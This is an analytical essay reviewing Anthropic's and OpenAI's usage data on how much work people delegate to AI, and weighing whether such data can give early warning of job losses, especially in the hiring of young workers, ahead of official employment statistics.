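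Anthropic thinks the product probably matters more than the model behind it, because most of the gap remains when both products use the same model. This seems reasonable, but the gap is good evidence that people delegate more in Claude Code and weaker evidence that Claude Code makes them do so, because the comparison doesn't hold the users constant. Someone who writes a personal essay in chat may care about every sentence, while a programmer who needs articles to fill a new website may accept the first version. If the essayist switched to Claude Code, she might still want 13 rounds. She might also edit the file herself, and the count of prompts wouldn't include those edits.

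Another result in the same report suggests that people stay closely involved in valuable work. Anthropic sorted work conversations in chat and Cowork by the typical wage for the task. In the highest-paid third, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the lowest-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic considers this closer to augmenting workers than to displacing them. But the result does not cover Claude Code, and if the people most willing to hand over valuable work have already moved to it, the remaining chat conversations will look more collaborative than work with Claude as a whole.

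### How a change in the product mix can hide delegation

Because automation differs so much between products, the overall share depends on how much people use each one. Take an invented case in which chat makes up 80% of use and has an automation share of 45%, while the API makes up 20% and has a share of 75%. The overall automation share is 51%:

0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.51

Now suppose that chat falls to 40% of use and its automation share drops to 42%, while the API grows to 60% of use and stays at 75%. The overall share is then about 62%:

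0.40 × 0.42 + 0.60 × 0.75 ≈ 0.62

Automation would have risen by almost eleven points overall. The move to the API adds twelve points, and the three-point fall in chat subtracts about one. Somebody who followed only the chat figure might conclude that people were handing over less.

The figures for both products can even fall while the total rises. Suppose that 80 of every 100 uses are in chat and 20 are through the API, and that programmers account for 20 of the 80 in chat. Programmers automate 60% of the time and other chat users 40%, which gives the same 45% for chat as before. If the programmers all move to the API and start automating 70% of the time, chat drops to 40% because it has lost its heaviest automators. The API drops from 75% to 72.5% because the programmers automate less than its existing customers. Yet the total rises from 51% to 53%, because the programmers now delegate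 more and everyone else delegates as much as before.

These numbers exaggerate the effect to make it visible, but the real data are similar in some ways. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. Anthropic describes this as coding moving from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated use in the API. Over the same period, augmentation rose on Claude.ai and automation fell in the API. Someone looking at each product separately could easily conclude that delegation was declining.

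The published figures are not enough to establish whether the total rose. Anthropic analyzed a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million records from the API, and equal samples don't show the relative size of the two products. To publish their sizes, Anthropic would have to choose a unit, and a single API request, a chat and a Claude Code session of several hours are not equal amounts of work. Counting requests would give agents a very large weight, because one job can involve hundreds of requests. If Anthropic counted conversations instead, agents would get too little weight, because a day's work would count the same as a quick translation.

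### What the series says about the trend

The automation share on Claude.ai shows no clear trend. It has stayed between 41% and 49%, and changing the classifier can by itself shift it by about half that range. The August 2025 figure therefore isn't proof that people are steadily handing over their work, nor is the November figure proof that they have stopped.

Delegation has probably increased across Anthropic's products as a whole. Claude Code and Cowork have grown rapidly, people give Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and coding has been moving toward the more automated products. But this conclusion relies on comparisons between products, and the series doesn't show how large the increase is.

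The automation share also leaves out how much people use Claude in total. If the number of conversations doubled while the share fell from 49% to 45%, the number of automated conversations would still rise by about 84%. The amount of work that moves from people to AI, which matters to concerns about gradual disempowerment, can therefore grow quickly while the automation share falls.

Measuring hours would capture more of this. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Anthropic is a very unusual employer, so the ratio is weak evidence about other companies. But measuring a similar ratio across a broad group of firms every few months would track the trend better than the share of conversations does.

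Anthropic could also make the existing series more useful by publishing a combined figure that weights each product by its use. Without one, the series is least reliable when people are moving from chat to agents, which is also when an early warning about delegation would be most valuable.

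## What does OpenAI measure, and how does its picture differ?

Anthropic's figures describe the users of one assistant, and a large share of them write software. ChatGPT's users are a much broader group. By July 2025 it had about 700 million weekly users, equal to roughly a tenth of the world's adults, and they sent 18 billion messages a week. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what those messages are for. Its introduction cites Kulveit and colleagues on AI's effects on society, but none of its five classifiers measures influence.

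### One message from each conversation

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one user message at random from each. They included only the Free, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves, and not the Business, Enterprise and Education plans. They also excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who were logged out, gave their age as under 18, or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Leaving out those who opted out probably removes some work use, because people who handle confidential documents have more reason to opt out.

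No researcher read the messages. A program called Privacy Filter strips out personal details, and a language model then gives each message a label from a fixed list. The model also receives up to ten earlier messages, since a request like "10 more" is unclear on its own. A fixed list is less likely to expose private details than Clio's free-text summaries, but it can't reveal a use that nobody thought to include.

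To check the labels, Chatterji and colleagues compared them with human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog review of the paper, reports that this check used 149 conversations. That would make it about as small as Anthropic's tests. People who volunteer their chats also may not resemble ordinary users.

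OpenAI's study improves on Anthropic's original method in one respect, because it uses employment data to identify people's occupations rather than inferring them from tasks. A vendor supplied this data from public sources for about 130,000 ChatGPT users. Chatterji and colleagues could run only approved queries on the combined data and received results only for groups of at least 100 users. About 40,000 of these users had usable occupation data, so the results cover broad groups of jobs, but they describe what people in those jobs use ChatGPT for.

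### A shrinking share of a growing total

One classifier labels a message as work if it is likely to be part of someone's job. "Rewrite this HR complaint" counts as work, but "does ice reduce pimples?" doesn't. The share of messages that were for work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, but the number of work messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day because total use grew almost sixfold.

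Chatterji and colleagues attribute the falling work share mainly to existing users changing what they used ChatGPT for. Company accounts may also explain part of the decline. Suppose an accountant uses her personal account for both spreadsheets and recipes, and then her employer buys ChatGPT Enterprise. Her spreadsheet work moves to an account outside the sample, leaving only her recipes, so the work share falls even if she uses ChatGPT for more work than before.

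The classifier most relevant to delegation sorts messages by what the user wants. *Asking* means seeking information or advice, such as what to look for in a health plan. *Doing* means requesting output that ChatGPT mostly creates, such as an email or code. *Expressing* covers messages that do neither, such as greetings.

Over the whole period, 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing. Among work messages, 56% were doing, 35% were asking and 9% were expressing. Much of the doing at work was writing. In about two thirds of all writing requests, the user supplied the text, for example to have it edited or translated.

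In July 2024, asking and doing each made up about 46% of messages. By late June 2025, asking had risen to 51.6% and doing had fallen to 34.6%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the paper, presents the growth of asking as a sign that people value ChatGPT most "as an advisor". However, total messages grew about fivefold over the same period, so the number of doing messages roughly quadrupled.

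Some "doing" messages have also moved out of the sample. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to around 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming may have moved to the API and to agents. The chat figures would then leave out some of the people who delegate most, as on Claude.ai.

### How each company would label a dismissal letter

"Doing" and "automation" sound alike, but OpenAI's label depends on what the user wants, while Anthropic's depends on how the user and the assistant divide the work. Suppose a sales manager has to cut one of the five people on his team. Going by the two companies' definitions, his use of a chatbot would probably get these labels:

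| What the manager does | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a dismissal letter and uses the first draft | Doing | Automation (directive) |
| Asks for the letter, then for a warmer tone and a paragraph on final pay | Doing | Augmentation (task iteration) |
| Writes the letter himself and asks whether it has mistakes | Asking | Augmentation (validation) |
| Pastes in everyone's sales figures and asks whom to dismiss | Asking | Automation (directive) |

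The assistant writes the letter in the first two cases, so OpenAI's label stays the same. Anthropic's label changes because the manager asked for revisions. OpenAI's classifier might not detect the revisions, since its input includes only the sampled message and what came before it.

The manager's request for advice on whom to dismiss matters most for human influence, because the assistant's answer may settle who loses their job. When he asks for the letter, he has already made that decision, and the assistant helps only with the wording. Yet OpenAI gives the request for advice the more harmless-sounding label. The manager can still reject the advice, and neither label shows whether he does.

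A chatbot that people use mainly for advice can therefore shape many decisions without producing any finished work. Chatterji and colleagues also matched messages to O\*NET's broad work activities, and their results suggest that this kind of use is common. "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" was one of the top two activities at work in every occupational group where they could rank at least two. Asking was also more common among highly paid professionals, who often make decisions that affect other people. It made up 47% of work messages in computer-related occupations and 32% in nonprofessional ones. A fall in the share of doing is therefore weak evidence that people are keeping control of their decisions.

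### GDPval and what AI could take over

Usage data covers only work that people have already brought to an AI system. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) call such data a lagging indicator, because a new technology can take years or decades to spread through an economy. They instead tested directly whether AI models can do valuable work.

OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mostly on a computer. To identify the computer-based occupations, it had its GPT-4o model label each O\*NET task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks weighted more heavily. The 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

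Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. A typical expert would need about seven hours to complete one.

For 220 of these tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked work by people and by AI models without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess the source because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the results depend a good deal on judgment.

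Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with the experts rating 47.6% of its products as good as or better than the human expert's. GPT-5 was the most accurate, and OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly over time. These results cover models from 2025 and earlier, so they are a baseline for comparison rather than an estimate of what AI can do now.

Later scores call for some extra caution, because scores can rise faster than performance on similar work when developers target a particular test. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a recurring report on its business customers, lists targeted efforts to improve performance on tests such as GDPval among the reasons agents are becoming more useful for office work.

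GDPval measures what work AI could take over, so its scores would be the same if no business had ever used AI. Even as a measure of ability, the test leaves out much of what makes a job difficult, so a model that matches the expert in half of the comparisons can't necessarily do half of anyone's job. Each request comes with full instructions, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded physical work and tasks that require private information, a company's own software or conversations with coworkers.

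If writing the dismissal letter were a GDPval task, experts could judge whether the letter was clear and complete. Their ratings wouldn't show whether managers let AI write such letters or choose whom to dismiss. GDPval gives early warning, but little idea of when AI will take over the work. The delay can be long, as it was for factories, which took decades to reorganize around electric motors after the motors became available.

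### What OpenAI's 2026 data add on delegation

OpenAI's research on agents comes closer to measuring the work people delegate to AI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, the company's agent for software and office work. They describe its use as delegated production, because people mostly ask Codex to carry out work such as fixing code, drafting documents or analyzing data.

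They compared how much three groups used Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026. The second measure in the table counts output tokens, the units of text that a model writes, each about three quarters of an English word.

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Company accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI employees | nearly all | 99.8% |

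Companies already use agents more than chat when use is measured in tokens, but most employees with company accounts don't use Codex at all. Even among engineers with company accounts, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens but only 26.8% for the average engineer, because a minority uses it very heavily. Token counts also make agent use look larger because agents write a lot of text while working through a task. OpenAI acknowledges that a long response may add less value than a short one.

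Growth rates can mislead for similar reasons. In *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI reports that weekly Codex users among its business customers grew 108-fold in legal roles after February and fivefold in engineering. The number of legal users was probably tiny to begin with. In June, the average legal worker at the companies Johnston and colleagues studied still generated only 1.9% of their tokens with Codex.

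The gap between the heaviest business users and other companies is also growing. OpenAI ranks companies each month by output tokens per active user. In January 2026, the top tenth produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical companies, and by June they produced 8.3 times as many. If delegation does weaken human influence, it may do so in a small group of companies long before the average across all companies changes much.

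Johnston and colleagues also used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users in their sample who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. This is the most direct evidence in OpenAI's data that people are delegating larger pieces of work. However, the sample covers 0.1% of individual users, all of whom allow OpenAI to train on their data, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the time estimates as directional, not exact.

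The measure would also rise if people used Codex more often. Suppose one request in a hundred represents more than eight hours of work. Someone who makes 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one that large, while someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Measuring the share of all requests above eight hours would distinguish bigger tasks from more frequent use.

In one week in June, about two thirds of Codex users with company accounts outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's own employees, 28.6% had five or more running at some point. These employees have training, unlimited access and colleagues who build the tools, so their habits may show where other companies are heading or may just reflect an unusual workplace.

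Codex also has far fewer users than ChatGPT. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly Codex users in early June, whereas OpenAI says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. In February, OpenAI (2026) turned the 2025 study into Signals, a regular public release of usage data for ordinary ChatGPT users. Signals keeps the three classes of asking, doing and expressing, and adds small random changes to the published statistics so that nobody can identify an individual from them.

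Work-related messages have fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total in the Signals series, as Rijo reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). The latest figure, for September 2026, is higher than the 27% that Chatterji and colleagues found for June 2025, but this doesn't mean that work use has recovered, because Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) found that the two series differ even for the same month. In June 2025, requests for information made up about 24% of messages in Chatterji and colleagues' paper and 18.3% in Signals, although both used the same classifier prompts.

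OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing", or delegating tasks, at work as outside it. A similar gap already existed in the 2025 study, where 56% of work messages were "doing", compared with roughly 30% of other messages, as implied by the study's figures. The 2026 result helps describe how people work with ChatGPT, but because it compares two settings rather than two points in time, it is weak evidence for the shift towards delegation that the title suggests.

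Signals offers better evidence that people are using ChatGPT for more kinds of work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduced data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Search Engine Journal reports that, in countries with complete data, the ten most common activities fell from 56.0% of work messages in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. The change is modest, and it could come from new users, existing users trying new things, or both.

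OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows individual users instead, and finds that they had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up. But the count includes every kind of task a user has ever tried, so it can't fall, and a person who tries translation once and never returns to it still counts as having broadened their use.

### Where the companies' data agree and where they can't be compared

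Data from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that people delegate more to agents than in chat, and that software work moved to agents first, with other office work now following. In both companies' data, personal use also makes up a growing share of ordinary chat. Because the companies have different users and built their classifiers separately, these shared findings are stronger evidence than either company's data alone.

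Their percentages are much harder to compare. Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study concerned programming, while 37% of Claude conversations in Anthropic's first paper fell under computer and mathematical occupations. Claude probably attracts more programmers, but Anthropic also uses a broader category and counts only conversations that pass its filter for occupational tasks.

OpenAI counts messages in ChatGPT and tokens in its comparison with Codex, while Anthropic counts conversations and API requests. Because these units differ, averaging OpenAI's 56% for "doing" at work with Anthropic's 45% for automation would not give an average rate of delegation.

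Even the companies' similar-looking figures on agent use aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's is a median and Anthropic's is a ratio for the whole company. The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on a day in June, while Anthropic had six agent hours for every hour of employee work. A few people who run many agents can raise Anthropic's ratio a lot, but they would barely affect a median. At OpenAI, employees in the top 1% each had agents running for a combined 71 hours or more a day.

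The companies could solve part of this problem by labeling the same conversations. Chatterji and colleagues have already published their labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages. If Anthropic ran its classifiers on the conversations those messages came from, researchers could see how often the "doing" and "automation" labels coincide. They would still have to account for differences in users and products.

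Neither company's data cover the whole economy. A business that uses only Google's Gemini, or only a freely available model on its own servers, appears in neither dataset, while a worker who uses both Claude and ChatGPT appears in both. If an insurer moved its claims processing from OpenAI to a competitor, OpenAI would record less delegation even though the insurer delegated as much as before. OpenAI also reports on different groups of customers in separate publications. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) says that Signals probably underrepresents business and technical use because it excludes company accounts and Codex. Excluding company accounts matters because OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported more than 1 million business customers.

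Most of these figures are shares of AI use, so they wouldn't measure the economy even with more users or better coverage. To find out how much of a country's work people have handed over to AI, researchers would also need to know how much work people do without it. Doing could make up 56% of work messages whether AI does 1% of an economy's work or half of it.

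## Can usage data warn of job losses before official statistics do?

One way to connect AI use with the wider economy is to match it with employment records for each occupation. The companies' data should suit job loss better than any other harm, since employment statistics are also sorted by occupation. If usage data can't give early warning of job losses, it is unlikely to do so for a more diffuse harm such as lost influence.

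### Observed exposure

In March 2026, two economists at Anthropic tried to use usage data to warn of job losses before official statistics do. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) introduced observed exposure, a measure that combines what AI could do in theory with the tasks people already use it for.

The theoretical part uses *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which rates whether a language model could help people do each O\*NET task at least twice as fast. A task scores 1 if the model alone could provide that speedup, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

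A task that scores above zero counts as covered once enough work-related use of it appears in Claude's data. Anthropic gives a covered task full weight if the use is automated and half weight if it is augmentative, then averages the tasks by how much of the job's time they take. As a formula, this is roughly:

observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × covered × weight)

Here "covered" is 1 or 0, and the weight is 1 or 0.5. An invented bookkeeper shows how it works:

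| Task | Share of time | Could AI speed it up? | Use of Claude at work | Adds to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 45% | Yes | Common, automated | 45 points |
| Reconciling accounts | 20% | Yes | Common, augmentative | 10 points |
| Writing to customers who pay late | 15% | Yes | Too rare to count | 0 |
| Collecting paper receipts | 20% | No | None | 0 |

The bookkeeper's observed exposure is 55%. Her theoretical exposure is 80%, if a model alone could speed up the first three tasks. The coverage measure in Handa and colleagues' paper would give 50%, because it counts two of her four tasks without weighting them by time.

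Because a task is either covered or not, the measure can jump. If the letters to late payers became just common enough to count, and people automated them, the bookkeeper's exposure would rise from 55% to 70% even if only a few bookkeepers had changed how they work. It would then stay at 70% while the rest made the same change. The measure is more useful for detecting that a kind of work has begun to move to AI than for tracking how much of it has moved.

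Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, though this doesn't mean that AI does 75% of programming. Customer service representatives come next, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have zero exposure because their tasks hardly appear in Claude's usage data.

In broader occupational groups, language models are used for much less work than they could speed up. They could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure is only 33%. Some of the gap comes from law or habit. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully suited to a language model, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do it.

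Massenkoff and McCrory checked their measure against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of observed exposure, while the theoretical scores alone show no such relationship. This is mild support at best, because Massenkoff and McCrory note that the government's past projections have been little better than extending existing trends. A measure could therefore agree with the projections and still predict jobs poorly.

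### Unemployment and the hiring of young workers

Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and doesn't have one, which is close to the harm people worry about. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% who had no exposure.

They checked whether the unemployment gap between these two groups changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Comparing the gap before and after removes the effect of anything that changes unemployment equally in both groups. If a recession raised unemployment by two percentage points in each, the gap would stay the same and they would attribute none of the rise to AI.

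The change in the gap was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point or more. About 160 million Americans are employed, so the most exposed quarter is about 40 million people. AI could therefore have pushed nearly 400,000 of them into unemployment without the method clearly detecting it. A white-collar version of the Great Recession, which would double unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, would be easy to detect.

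The method would also miss some harm that spreads to unexposed workers. If laid-off office workers took bar and kitchen jobs from other people, unemployment would rise in both the exposed and unexposed groups, and the gap between them might barely change.

McCrory repeated the comparison in July 2026 and again found "no relative deterioration" in the more exposed occupations, according to IBTimes UK's *Sugarcoating the Risk*. In August, McCrory (2026) pointed out in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that there is still no job in which AI systematically handles every task.

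Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have proposed that some jobs follow an "O-ring" model, in which all the tasks have to go well for the result to be worth anything. An employer then still needs the worker as long as at least one important task is beyond AI. This may explain why unemployment has stayed low, but it isn't entirely reassuring. If most jobs are like this, observed exposure could climb from 20% to 90% with few layoffs, and the last ten points could then eliminate the jobs. It would therefore be a mistake to look for a steady relationship between exposure and job losses in the early years.

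For workers aged 22 to 25, unemployment in exposed occupations was also flat, but hiring fell. The share of young workers starting a job in an unexposed occupation held steady at about 2% a month. The share starting one in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates visibly diverged in 2024. On average since ChatGPT's release, young workers' rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. There was no such fall for workers over 25.

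The 14% is barely statistically significant, and people often describe job changes inaccurately in surveys. TechInformed reported that Anthropic also corrected the chart of this result three days after publication because it had reversed the labels of the two groups. The finding is weak on its own, but it is consistent with an earlier result from a much larger dataset.

### What payroll records show

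In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 million and 5 million employees. Payroll records avoid the errors of surveys because they show who was actually paid.

Researchers sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure and compared employment within each age group. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89% of its original size rather than 110%).

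This 19% gap is the study's main result. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

The reported relative decline has grown since the first version in August 2025, partly because the method changed. The first version reported 13% and the next one 16%, both after adjusting for events at individual firms. The 2026 version does not make this adjustment. Under the new method, the relative decline grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

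The decline came from employers hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before 2022, whereas a wave of layoffs would have made this more common. The drop was at least as large for them as for young workers in the least exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't need Anthropic's data for these findings, because their main measure of exposure is the theoretical one from Eloundou and colleagues. They used the Economic Index to learn more about the cause. For each occupation, they looked at how much of the related Claude use counted as automation and how much as augmentation, which they call complementary use.

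Employment of young workers fell in the occupations with the most automation, but not in those with the most complementary use. In a calculation that included automation, complementary use and total use, only automation was associated with a statistically significant decline for the youngest workers. For this age group, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, a typical difference between occupations. The effect shrank steadily with age. For workers aged 41 to 49, a similar increase in complementary use was associated with employment growth 2.4 percentage points higher.

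This finding is the Economic Index's most useful contribution to research on jobs so far. It held with Anthropic's data from March 2025 and with later editions, even though the overall automation share rose and fell between them. Comparing occupations with each other is less sensitive to a change of classifier than tracking one percentage over time, because a change that raises every occupation's automation share equally leaves their order the same.

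The evidence on complementary use is less clear. The occupations that score low on it are a poor comparison because they include many in which people hardly use Claude. However, excluding occupations with little use gives similar results. The pattern across occupations was also mixed in the later editions.

If the split matters this much, it is a problem for observed exposure. A job in which people use Claude as a collaborator for every task scores 50%, and so does a job in which Claude automates the tasks that fill half of the working time and nobody uses it for the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results suggest that young workers would do much worse in the second job. Giving collaborative use half weight is a reasonable first guess, but a measure meant to warn of job losses should probably report the two kinds of use separately.

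### Is AI the cause?

Fortune (2026) reported that critics immediately objected to the first version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

One objection is that employment in exposed and unexposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, when office work was safer than restaurant work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline took them below it. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, which makes high rates a less likely cause.

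Remote work is another possible cause. The jobs that people can do from home are often the same ones that AI can help with, and remote work could plausibly reduce the hiring of beginners by itself, because it is harder to train someone you rarely meet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler's data on how much each occupation works from home. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth before adjusting for remote work, and by 15.2 points after. This evidence suggests that remote work may account for some of the decline, but not most of it.

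Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the 17.9-point decline to 9.1 points. Adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together cuts it to 8.0 points, with a margin of error that runs from a decline of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. Employers may therefore have become less interested in young graduates for reasons that have little to do with AI.

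But this adjustment may remove too much. AI is good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that people learn in college. If it reduces the demand for graduates, comparing only occupations with similar numbers of graduates hides part of AI's effect. A similar divergence appears in jobs that don't require a degree, which education alone doesn't explain well.

The ADP sample also has a larger share of large firms and AI-exposed occupations than the country as a whole, and it leaves out new businesses that might be hiring, because it includes only firms that existed throughout the period. The gap is smaller in national surveys. However, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30 that year, so any decline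 that began earlier must have another cause.

### Studies that find little change

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, use the Current Population Survey to track how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. According to Anthropic's summary, they reason that any important restructuring of the economy by AI would change how workers are distributed across jobs. So far, they have found nothing remarkable.

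Their measure is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore an earlier mix of jobs. If clerks went from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses from 10% to 12%, the measure would be 2%. The lab also found no sign that Anthropic's figures for automation or augmentation were related to changes in employment or unemployment. Separating automation from augmentation was not informative here, although it was in the payroll study.

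The two studies can both be right, because they look at different groups. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 19% shortfall among those workers is only about 1% of all jobs:

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 0.01

A change that small, spread over three and a half years, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movement between occupations. The Yale series is good evidence against a rapid transformation of the whole labor market, but weaker evidence against an effect confined to beginners.

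Danish research is harder to reconcile with a large effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations on whether they used AI chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. This measures AI use more directly than the American studies, which infer it from a worker's occupation. Chatbots were already common in these jobs, and users reported saving time. Yet the study found essentially no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than a few percent.

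Their records end in 2024, before agents became common in office work, so the result is weak evidence about the years since. Studies of adopters could also miss a negative effect, because workers and firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those who do may have been growing faster anyway. And a decline in hiring is hard to detect by studying people who already have a job.

### Why jobs that never existed are hard to count

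For *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's economists held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, from dental practices and a trucking firm to law firms and hedge funds. The companies reported few layoffs but less hiring.

Only two of the 58 had completely eliminated a role and put someone out of work, according to Under30CEO, a business site. About two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Ten had hired more people because of AI, mostly to introduce and support AI systems. Five had pushed out employees who refused to use it.

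Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) explains that most of the missing jobs were ones the companies would have needed to grow. One interviewee described buying tokens instead of hiring. Six startups built around AI estimated that, on average, they would need four times as many employees without it.

Nobody can directly check these claims about what would have happened without AI. A startup that needed four times the staff might never have found investors, in which case AI created its jobs rather than removing three quarters of them. A manager may find it easier to credit AI for a hiring freeze than to admit that sales are weak. Anthropic chose the companies for variety, and they aren't a representative sample. They are all its customers, so companies that tried Claude and gave up are missing.

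TechRadar, a technology news site, reported that only about 11% of the organizations had reduced hiring and 2% had laid people off. These figures may instead be shares of the nearly 300 individual uses of AI that the economists recorded, though the article doesn't describe them that way. Either way, reduced hiring was much more common than layoffs.

Official unemployment figures are badly suited to detecting a slowdown in hiring. Someone counts as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. When a firm doesn't create a post, nobody loses a job, and the person who would have filled it may stay with their old employer, accept worse work or go back to school, none of which counts as unemployment. A graduate looking for her first job is counted as unemployed, but she has no previous occupation, so researchers can't tell that AI-exposed employers were the ones that didn't hire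 her.

Even a large shortfall can go undetected in this way. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workers in exposed jobs, 80 are aged 22 to 25. If the number of young workers ends up 19% lower than it would have been, about 15 jobs are missing. If 5 of the 15 people who would have held them are unemployed and previously worked in a similar job, the group's unemployment rate rises by about half a percentage point, which is too little for Massenkoff and McCrory's method to detect.

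Payroll data works better because it counts jobs rather than unemployed people, but it also misses some workers. Nine of the 58 companies had cut contractors, including developers, customer service agents and lawyers. Much of this work had already moved abroad. One financial company had dropped well over a hundred overseas contractors who processed data or wrote software. They were never on an American payroll, and any who are now unemployed appear in another country's statistics.

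In principle, usage data has an advantage over official statistics. If Claude takes over the contractors' data processing, the work appears in Anthropic's API records from the first day, wherever the contractors lived. But those records wouldn't show whether Claude had replaced anyone.

### Has usage data led, matched or trailed?

So far, usage data has trailed official statistics. In ADP payroll records, employment growth for young workers began to fall behind that of older workers at the start of 2023. The Current Population Survey shows hiring into exposed jobs diverging from hiring into less exposed jobs in 2024. Anthropic published its first usage results only in February 2025. It reported a finding about young workers in March 2026, seven months after the first version of the study of the ADP records.

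The change began before the Economic Index existed, so the index could not have warned of its start. But a theoretical measure was available at the time. Eloundou and colleagues published their scores in March 2023, nearly two years before the index, and anyone could have used them to list jobs to watch. These scores separate the declining occupations from the growing ones about as well as total Claude usage does.

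Usage data added only the distinction between automation and complementary use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used conversations from 2025 and later to explain a change in employment that they measured from November 2022. Such an explanation can be correct and valuable, but it isn't a forecast. The causation could also run partly the other way, if firms that had already stopped hiring juniors gave the leftover work to Claude.

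A fair test would check whether the automation shares that Anthropic published in March 2025, left unchanged, predict later changes in young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues already have the payroll data for this, and the gap widened by four points between July 2025 and June 2026, so there is a change to predict.

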